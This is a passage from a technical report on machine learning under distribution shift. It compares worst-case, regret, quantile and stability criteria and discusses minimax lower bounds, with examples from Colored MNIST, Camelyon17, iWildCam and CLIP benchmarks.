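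On poorly aligned images, newer methods have little advantage over older ones. A combination of two older methods reached 57.2%, about the same as CLIPood. Teterwak and colleagues conclude that current methods mainly exploit what the model learned in pretraining and add few new features that generalise.

The 27.6-point drop between well-aligned and poorly aligned images overstates the role of unfamiliarity. A network trained on the target domain also loses 15.2 points, so the poorly aligned images are harder in general. Teterwak and colleagues found, for example, that images with small objects tend to have low alignment. The remaining 12.4 points are better evidence that a lack of target data matters more for images the pretrained model had not learned well.

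On poorly aligned images, the target-trained network outperforms CLIPood by an average of 7.6 points on four of the five datasets. On the fifth, TerraIncognita, CLIPood scored 19.9% and the target-trained network scored 83.2%. That difference accounts for about two thirds of the average gap across all five datasets.

The target-trained result, which Teterwak and colleagues call an upper bound, is not a minimax limit, because that network has labels from the target and a domain-generalisation learner does not. The network is also not the best possible predictor, since CLIPood did better on Office-Home, another of the datasets. The gap between a method's result and the target-trained result estimates how much the method could gain on one particular target, but it doesn't show whether a learner without target data could guarantee any of that gain.

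Pretraining can lower the minimax limit for a fixed shift set by widening the source. In the earlier scanner example, 30% of the target's films come from a scanner that never occurs in the source, so no learner can guarantee an error below 15%. This limit almost disappears if the pretraining data contain even a few labelled films from that scanner, but it stays at 15% if the scanner is missing from the pretraining data too.

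Other limits stay the same. Pretraining may help a network recognise digits, but it can't show how often colour will match the label in an unknown target, so the 25% limit for Colored MNIST applies to pretrained models too.

It is often unclear whether a benchmark's target domain lies outside a model's training data. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) reports that the domains within standard benchmarks are poorly separated and that CLIP does well on them without further training. The paper suggests that these benchmarks are too easy for large models, possibly because the pretraining data contain similar images. As a harder test, it proposes training CLIP on ImageNet and evaluating it on a wider range of domains, including some with different labels.

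Teterwak and colleagues found direct evidence that target domains occur in pretraining data. The similarity between a test image and its nearest neighbour in a collection of 400 million images predicted accuracy only weakly, while the test image's alignment with its correct label predicted it much better. The idea that pretraining widens the source could still be right, because a similar image is of little use if the model did not learn the right label from it. But the alignment score comes close to measuring whether the pretrained model already gets the image right, so its strong link with later accuracy is partly to be expected.

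### Dividing a measured error into parts

A high error on new domains can arise at different stages of training. Galstyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues, in *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms*, separate these stages in networks that first turn an image into features and then apply a linear classifier. They compare four error rates:

- $r_0$ is the network's error on the training domains.
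- $r_1$ is the lowest error on the test domains that any linear classifier could reach with the same features.
- $r_2$ is the test error of the linear classifier that is best for the training and test domains together.
- $r_3$ is the network's actual test error.

The actual error is then

$$r_3=\underbrace{r_0}_{\text{underfitting}}+\underbrace{(r_1-r_0)}_{\text{lost information}}+\underbrace{(r_2-r_1)}_{\text{misalignment}}+\underbrace{(r_3-r_2)}_{\text{classifier does not transfer}}.$$

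Information is lost if the features no longer distinguish the classes in the test domains. Misalignment means that the features distinguish them, but the training and test domains need different classifiers. In the last part, a good common classifier exists, but training did not find it.

Methods that penalise differences between domains can cause underfitting. Sener and Koltun (2023), in *Domain Generalization without Excess Empirical Risk*, looked at published results for WILDS. CORAL had a smaller drop from source to target accuracy than ERM on seven of nine problems, but ERM had the higher target accuracy on seven of nine. CORAL's lower source accuracy outweighed its smaller drop. They propose minimising the penalty while keeping the training loss optimal, but acknowledge that this makes no sense where source and target accuracy conflict, as in Colored MNIST.

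Galstyan and colleagues used a different version of Colored MNIST, in which every domain assigns its own colour to each of three digits. Most methods had almost no training error and kept the information needed to tell the digits apart, but their error on new domains was usually above 80%. One method penalised any statistical dependence between features and domain. With the right penalty strength, its test error was 9%, the same as its training error. The other methods' errors were therefore mostly avoidable on this task, although choosing the penalty strength required labelled data from an additional domain.

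On Camelyon17, a WILDS dataset of tissue images from five hospitals, the main problem was that the learned features had lost information. A network trained with ERM from random weights had an error of 28.7% at the test hospital. When Galstyan and colleagues instead took a network pretrained on ImageNet, kept its features fixed and trained only the linear classifier, ERM's error fell to 7.0%. They estimated that no linear classifier on these features could have an error below 6.2%, so choosing a better one could lower the error by less than one percentage point.

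This estimate is rough. At the validation hospital, the same procedure gave a minimum of 12.3%, but ERM reached 9.7%. Galstyan and colleagues explain that their search may not find the best classifier. The estimate also applies only to one set of features, so it is not a limit for all learners.

For DomainBed's Colored MNIST, we can work out which parts of the error no learner could remove. If, in the hardest test, the network's features retain both shape and colour but its classifier relies on colour, then $r_0=15\%$, $r_1=10\%$, $r_2=25\%$ and $r_3=90\%$. Underfitting and lost information together contribute 10 percentage points, misalignment contributes 15, and the classifier's failure to transfer contributes 65.

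If shape is reliable and $p$ is unknown, these parts have a direct interpretation:

- The first 10 points are noise. Even someone who knew the target exactly could not predict its labels any better.
- The next 15 points are an identification limit, the difference between this noise and the minimax error of 25%.
- The last 65 points are avoidable, because following shape removes them.

If shape may also reverse, the identification limit accounts for 40 points and the other 40 are avoidable. The training data, the network and its measured error are the same in both cases.

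No such division is available for Camelyon17. The drop from 28.7% to 7.0% shows that at least 21.7 points were avoidable for a learner with access to pretrained features. Some of the remaining 7% may be unavoidable because of wrong labels, and repeated diagnoses by several pathologists could help to estimate how much. Some may be due to having only three training hospitals. To calculate that part, we would have to specify how new hospitals can differ from those three.

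## Is the worst case the right thing to bound?

Even if we had a complete list of the hospitals where a predictor might be used, we would still have to decide how to score it on them. Robust risk is the predictor's risk at the worst hospital. Other criteria can rank the same predictors in the opposite order, and each has its own lower bounds.

### Reasons for and against the worst case

Worst-case guarantees matter most when good results in one place cannot make up for a failure in another. Namkoong, Ma and Glynn (2022), in *Minimax Optimal Estimation of Stability Under Distribution Shift*, mention a commercial sepsis model, used by hundreds of American hospitals, that performed much worse than its vendor claimed. A low average error across hospitals does not help patients at a hospital where such a model fails.

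Worst-case bounds also matter when someone is trying to cause errors. *Regret-Optimal Wasserstein-Robust Linear Regression* (Nietert and Kuhn, 2026) models an adversary who picks source and target distributions within a given Wasserstein-2 distance of each other and shows the learner only the source. Such an adversary looks for hard instances, so their rarity in ordinary data doesn't protect the learner.

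A third reason is that averaging over future shifts requires a probability for each one, and often nobody can justify these probabilities. An upper bound on robust risk is also an upper bound on the average risk over the shift set, whatever the probabilities are.

A lower bound does not carry over in this way. In the marker example, no learner can guarantee an error below 50%. But if the marker means pneumonia at 99% of new hospitals, a predictor that follows it has an average error of 1%. *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization* (Eastwood, Robey and colleagues, 2022) argues that worst-case outcomes are unlikely in practice and that preparing for them tends to make predictors too conservative.

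### One noisy domain can decide the result

Another objection applies even if every domain in the shift set is sure to occur. Suppose the best possible error is 40% in domain A, because its labels are noisy, and 5% in domain B. Regret here means the excess risk on one target.

| Predictor | Error in A | Error in B | Worst-case risk | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $f$ | 40% | 35% | 40% | 30 points |
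| $g$ | 42% | 6% | 42% | 2 points |

$f$ has the lower worst-case risk, and it is minimax-optimal because no predictor can have an error below 40% in A. But its error is only 2 points lower than $g$'s in A and 29 points higher in B, so its average error is lower only if more than 94% of targets resemble A. $g$ has the lower worst-case regret.

*Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift* (Agarwal and Zhang, 2022) gives a similar example. The task is to estimate the means of two distributions with a single number, under squared error. The first distribution always produces 0.1, and the second produces 0 or 1 with equal probability. If the only choices are 0.3 and 0.6, DRO picks 0.6 because its worst-case risk is 0.26, compared with 0.29 for 0.3. But the worst-case regret of 0.6 is 0.21, while that of 0.3 is only 0.03. If any number is allowed, DRO picks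 0.5, the mean of the second distribution, and the first has no effect on the choice.

Regret can also lead to a bad choice. In another of their examples, there are three predictors and two domains:

| Predictor | Error in domain 1 | Error in domain 2 | Worst-case risk | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0% | 100% | 100% | 60 points |
| Second | 50% | 90% | 90% | 50 points |
| Third | 51% | 40% | 51% | 51 points |

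Minimising worst-case regret selects the second predictor, which is one point better than the third in domain 1 and 50 points worse in domain 2. Agarwal and Zhang say the third, which DRO selects, is arguably the right choice. *Globalized Adversarial Regret Optimization* (2026) objects more generally that minimising regret can give up protection in bad scenarios to gain more in good ones. The resulting decision may do worse in the worst case than one that ignores uncertainty.

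### Minimax regret optimisation

Agarwal and Zhang call their method minimax regret optimisation (MRO). The learner has $n$ examples from the source and a finite list of possible targets, each of which reweights the source. For each target, the learner finds the lowest weighted loss that any candidate predictor achieves on the sample and subtracts it from the weighted loss of every other candidate predictor. It then chooses the predictor whose largest difference across the targets is smallest.

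Suppose the loss lies between 0 and 1 and no case is more than $B$ times as common in any target as in the source. Let $r^*$ be the smallest worst-case regret of any predictor in the class, and let $d$ measure the complexity of the class plus the logarithm of the number of targets. With high probability, the regret of MRO on every target is at most

$$r^*+O\left(\sqrt{\frac{Bd}{n}}+\frac{Bd}{n}\right).$$

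Agarwal and Zhang summarise the sampling error as $B/\sqrt n$, but their theorem gives the smaller $\sqrt{B/n}$, because weights that average 1 and never exceed $B$ have a mean square of at most $B$. So 100,000 source examples are about as useful as 10,000 from the target when $B=10$. The first term, $r^*$, does not shrink with more data, and is 2 points if $f$ and $g$ are the only choices.

For squared loss and a convex class (one that contains every weighted average of its members), the sampling error falls as $B/n$ when $r^*$ is zero. Agarwal and Zhang show that, for the same loss and type of class, the worst-case risk of DRO can approach its smallest possible value no faster than about $1/\sqrt n$.

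Their result concerns only DRO, but a two-point argument extends the $1/\sqrt n$ limit to every learner. Suppose the source mixes two domains equally, with mean labels 0 and 1 and noise variances $v_1$ and $v_2$, and the learner must predict one number $b$ for both. The risks are $v_1+b^2$ and $v_2+(1-b)^2$, so worst-case risk is lowest at $b=(1+v_2-v_1)/2$. A learner that misjudges $v_1-v_2$ by a small $\delta$ increases the worst-case risk by about $\delta/2$, and $n$ examples determine a variance only to within about $1/\sqrt n$. Worst-case regret is lowest at $b=1/2$ whatever the variances are.

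We cannot estimate regret if the target contains inputs that never occur in the source. If 42% of the predictions on films from a new scanner are wrong, the regret could be 2 or 42 percentage points, depending on how noisy the labels are, and we cannot determine which from source data. We can still calculate the largest regret over all targets in the shift set, as in the marker example, but this again requires assuming which targets are possible.

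Another problem is that a large network may overfit, matching even noisy labels perfectly under every weighting of the training sample. The estimated best loss is then zero for every target, so estimated regret equals estimated risk and MRO makes the same choice as DRO.

Finding the solution can also take a lot of computation. Agarwal and Zhang's algorithm runs weighted ERM repeatedly, as Montasser and colleagues' does, but adjusts the weights by regret. Agarwal and Zhang suggest $n^2$ rounds, which would be 100 million for 10,000 examples, though about $n$ rounds are enough for the $1/\sqrt n$ rate. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that classical minimax-regret problems are NP-hard (no efficient general algorithm is known) even in static settings.

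The benefit of minimising worst-case regret is clearest when domains differ in noise. In an experiment in *Worst-case low-rank approximations* (2026), a method that did this had a lower worst-case reconstruction error than a method that minimised that error directly. With unequal noise across domains, the regret method came close to the solution for noise-free data.

Proving a lower bound on worst-case regret means showing that every learner has some target on which it does worse than the best predictor for that target by a stated amount. Noise alone cannot produce such a bound, because it also affects the best predictor. The minimax excess risk defined at the start of this report is worst-case regret, so many such bounds are known. Examples include Hanneke and Kpotufe's rates for transfer and the 25% limit for Colored MNIST when $p$ can take any value. It is an open question whether the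 sampling error has to grow with the number of targets. Agarwal and Zhang suspect that the logarithmic dependence on this number in their guarantee is unavoidable in general, but they do not prove it.

### Guarantees for most domains

Eastwood and colleagues propose a criterion between the average and the worst case. They assume that training and target domains are independent draws from one population of domains. The quantile risk of a predictor at level $\alpha$ is the smallest $t$ that satisfies

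$$\Pr_Q\big[R(f;Q)\le t\big]\ge\alpha,$$

where $Q$ is a random domain. If $\alpha=95\%$ and the quantile risk is 10%, the error is at most 10% in at least 95% of hospitals. Setting $\alpha=1$ gives the worst case, except that it ignores sets of domains with probability zero.

Their method, Empirical Quantile Risk Minimization (EQRM), fits a smooth distribution to a predictor's risks on the training domains and minimises the $\alpha$-quantile of that distribution. If the distribution is normal and $\alpha=95\%$, this quantile is the average risk plus 1.64 standard deviations. A higher $\alpha$ gives more weight to the standard deviation, so it favours predictors with similar risks in all domains.

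They tested it on iWildCam, a dataset of wildlife photos with 243 training cameras and 48 test cameras. Lower numbers are better:

| Method | Average loss | 90% quantile | Worst camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 1.31 | 2.73 | 5.25 |
| Group DRO | 1.73 | 3.36 | 5.54 |
| EQRM, $\alpha=0.9$ | 0.98 | 1.81 | 4.48 |
| EQRM, $\alpha=0.99$ | 0.99 | 2.00 | 3.55 |

Group DRO, which is designed to minimise the loss on the worst domain, did worse than ERM even on the worst camera. EQRM also had a lower average loss than ERM, although ERM is designed to minimise the average. Eastwood and colleagues suggest that the 48 test cameras may be too few to be representative, or may not come from the same population as the training cameras. On a much larger set of molecules, ERM had a slightly lower average loss (0.051 against 0.053 for EQRM with $\alpha=0.99$), but its worst-domain loss was more than twice as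 high (16.04 against 7.16). The domains in the molecule data contain only 3.6 molecules on average, so a few molecules can determine the worst result.

Eastwood and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption about sampling rarely holds, because hospitals, for example, share funders and service providers. They suggest choosing 100 American hospitals at random, training on their data and then using the system in all American hospitals. Even a random sample has to be large to include any of the worst hospitals. A random sample of four hospitals has an 81% chance of including none of the worst 5%, and the sample needs 59 hospitals to bring that chance below 5%.

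Quantile risk also doesn't limit the error in the remaining domains. The 95% quantile can be 10% even if the error is 100% in one hospital out of 20, so it offers little protection against an adversary who can choose the hospital. Quantile risk solves the noise problem only if the noisy domains are rare. If 3% of hospitals resemble A and the rest resemble B, the 95% quantile is 35% for $f$ and 6% for $g$. If 10% resemble A, it is 40% for $f$ and 42% for $g$, so $f$ is better again.

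A lower bound for quantile risk has to show that, for every learner, there is a population in which the learner has a high error in more than a share $1-\alpha$ of domains. Eastwood and colleagues prove only an upper bound, but Dwork, Hu and Shao prove a lower bound for some families of domains when some predictor succeeds in every domain. The share of domains in which they allow the learner to fail, $\gamma$, corresponds to $1-\alpha$.

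When no predictor succeeds everywhere, a two-point argument gives a stronger limit. Suppose a learner must choose between two predictors, each with an error of 50% in the hospitals where it fails and 10% elsewhere. One fails in 4.9% of hospitals and the other in a different 5.1%, so their 95% quantile risks are 10% and 50% respectively. If the learner doesn't know which is which, it needs about 68,000 hospitals to identify the better predictor with 95% confidence, even with unlimited data from each hospital.

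As the two shares approach 5%, the number of hospitals required grows without limit. For any fixed number of hospitals, the minimax excess quantile risk over all such populations is therefore at least 20 percentage points. This error comes from sampling, since a learner that knew the population would choose correctly. The upper bound of Eastwood and colleagues avoids the problem by comparing the estimated quantile at level $\alpha$ with the true quantile at a slightly lower level.

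### How much shift a system can tolerate

Worst-case and quantile criteria start from a set or population of domains and ask how high the risk can be. Namkoong and colleagues instead start from the highest acceptable average cost $y$ and ask how small a shift would exceed it. They define the stability of a system as

$$I_y(P)=\inf_Q\big\{\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P):\ \mathbb{E}_Q[\text{cost}]\ge y\big\},$$

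where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between target and source. They argue that an engineer can more easily choose an acceptable loss than a plausible size of shift. They compare this with the argument that smoking causes lung cancer, which people found credible because only an unrealistically strong hidden factor could have explained the data otherwise.

Two hypothetical predictors both have an average error of 5%. The first has this error for every group of patients, while the second is always right for 90% of patients and wrong half the time for the other 10%. If only the sizes of the groups can change, no shift raises the first predictor's error to 10%, so its stability is infinite. The second predictor's error reaches 10% when the difficult group grows from 10% to 20% of patients, which gives a stability of 0.044.

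Namkoong and colleagues compared rules for scheduling jobs in a simulated queue. A neural network had a slightly lower average cost than a simple rule (1,869 against 1,904), but the simple rule was slightly more stable (0.236 against 0.225). It was also more robust in simulations of five specific shifts, such as a sudden increase in arrivals.

Estimating stability can take a lot of data, because the answer depends on rare, expensive outcomes. They consider costs that exceed $t$ with a probability that falls roughly as $e^{-\sigma t}$, and a shape parameter $a$ between 1/2 and 1. Up to logarithmic factors, the minimax error is of order

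$$n^{-\min(1/2,\;a/(\sigma y))}.$$

With $a=0.9$ and $\sigma=1$, halving the error takes 4 times as many observations for a threshold of $y=1.5$, about 10 times as many for $y=3$ and about 1,000 times as many for $y=9$. The lower bound comes from applying Le Cam's method to two distributions that differ only in their far tails. If $\sigma$ may also vary slightly, no estimator can guarantee an error below the order of $1/\log n$. Namkoong and colleagues give this as an example of how a minimax bound over a large class can be too pessimistic.

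These slow rates require unbounded costs, so they do not apply to an error rate. The bound also applies only to measuring the stability of a given system. Namkoong and colleagues do not address learning, where a lower bound would have to show that no learner can reliably find a predictor with nearly the highest achievable stability. Like the $f$-divergence balls, stability does not account for inputs that never occur in the source, so a system can appear stable even if it fails on every film from a new scanner.

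### Bounds for the problem at hand

The supremum in a minimax bound usually covers sources as well as targets, so the bound may come from a source very unlike the one we have. An instance-dependent bound depends on the actual source, and sometimes on the actual target. It must still allow for some nearby alternatives, since a learner who knew the exact problem would need no data.

The lower bound in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* keeps the input distributions fixed and lets the true parameters vary within a ball around a given value, so the trace in the bound depends on the particular source and target. *Optimal Algorithms in Linear Regression under Covariate Shift* (2025) likewise reports the exact minimax rate for any given source–target pair in linear regression.

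Nietert and Kuhn derive a bound for each source when the target is unknown. For linear regression with one input and one label, suppose the source has coefficient $a$, input variance $s^2$ and residual variance $v$, and all means are zero. If the target can be any distribution within a small Wasserstein-2 distance $\varepsilon$ of this source, the smallest worst-case regret is approximately

$$\kappa\,\varepsilon^2,\qquad \kappa=1+a^2+\frac{v}{s^2}.$$

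This is an identification limit, because the learner knows the source exactly. With $a=v=1$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, the limit is 0.0003 when the input variance is 1 and 0.0102 when the variance is 0.01. A shift of the same size is 34 times as harmful in the second case because the input varies so little that small movements can greatly change the best coefficient.

They also prove a minimax rate of $\kappa\varepsilon^2$ over all problems whose condition number, the general version of this $\kappa$, is at most a given value. MRO attains it, as does least squares with a penalty on the largest factor by which the predictor can stretch an input. Ordinary least squares has no finite guarantee over this class, because the shift can make an input almost constant in the observed data, and that input's estimated coefficient can then be enormous. DRO attains the rate if there are few outputs, but with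 $p$ inputs and $m$ outputs it can be worse by a factor of order $\sqrt{\min(p,m)}+\sqrt{m/\kappa}$.

Such bounds partly answer the charge of pessimism. An easy source gives a low limit, and the hard alternatives are close to the actual problem rather than artificial. But the bounds do not show that the worst nearby target is likely to occur, so the objection of Eastwood and colleagues still applies to the bound of Nietert and Kuhn.

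Bounds that also depend on the actual target avoid this objection, but we can calculate them only if we know something about that target. In the earlier regression example, the two inputs had variances of 1 and 0.01 in the source. If the first input's variance stays at 1 in the target and the second's can be anything up to 1, the trace lies between 1 and 101. The trace is 2 if the target matches the source, but a guarantee we make before we know the target has to allow for 101.
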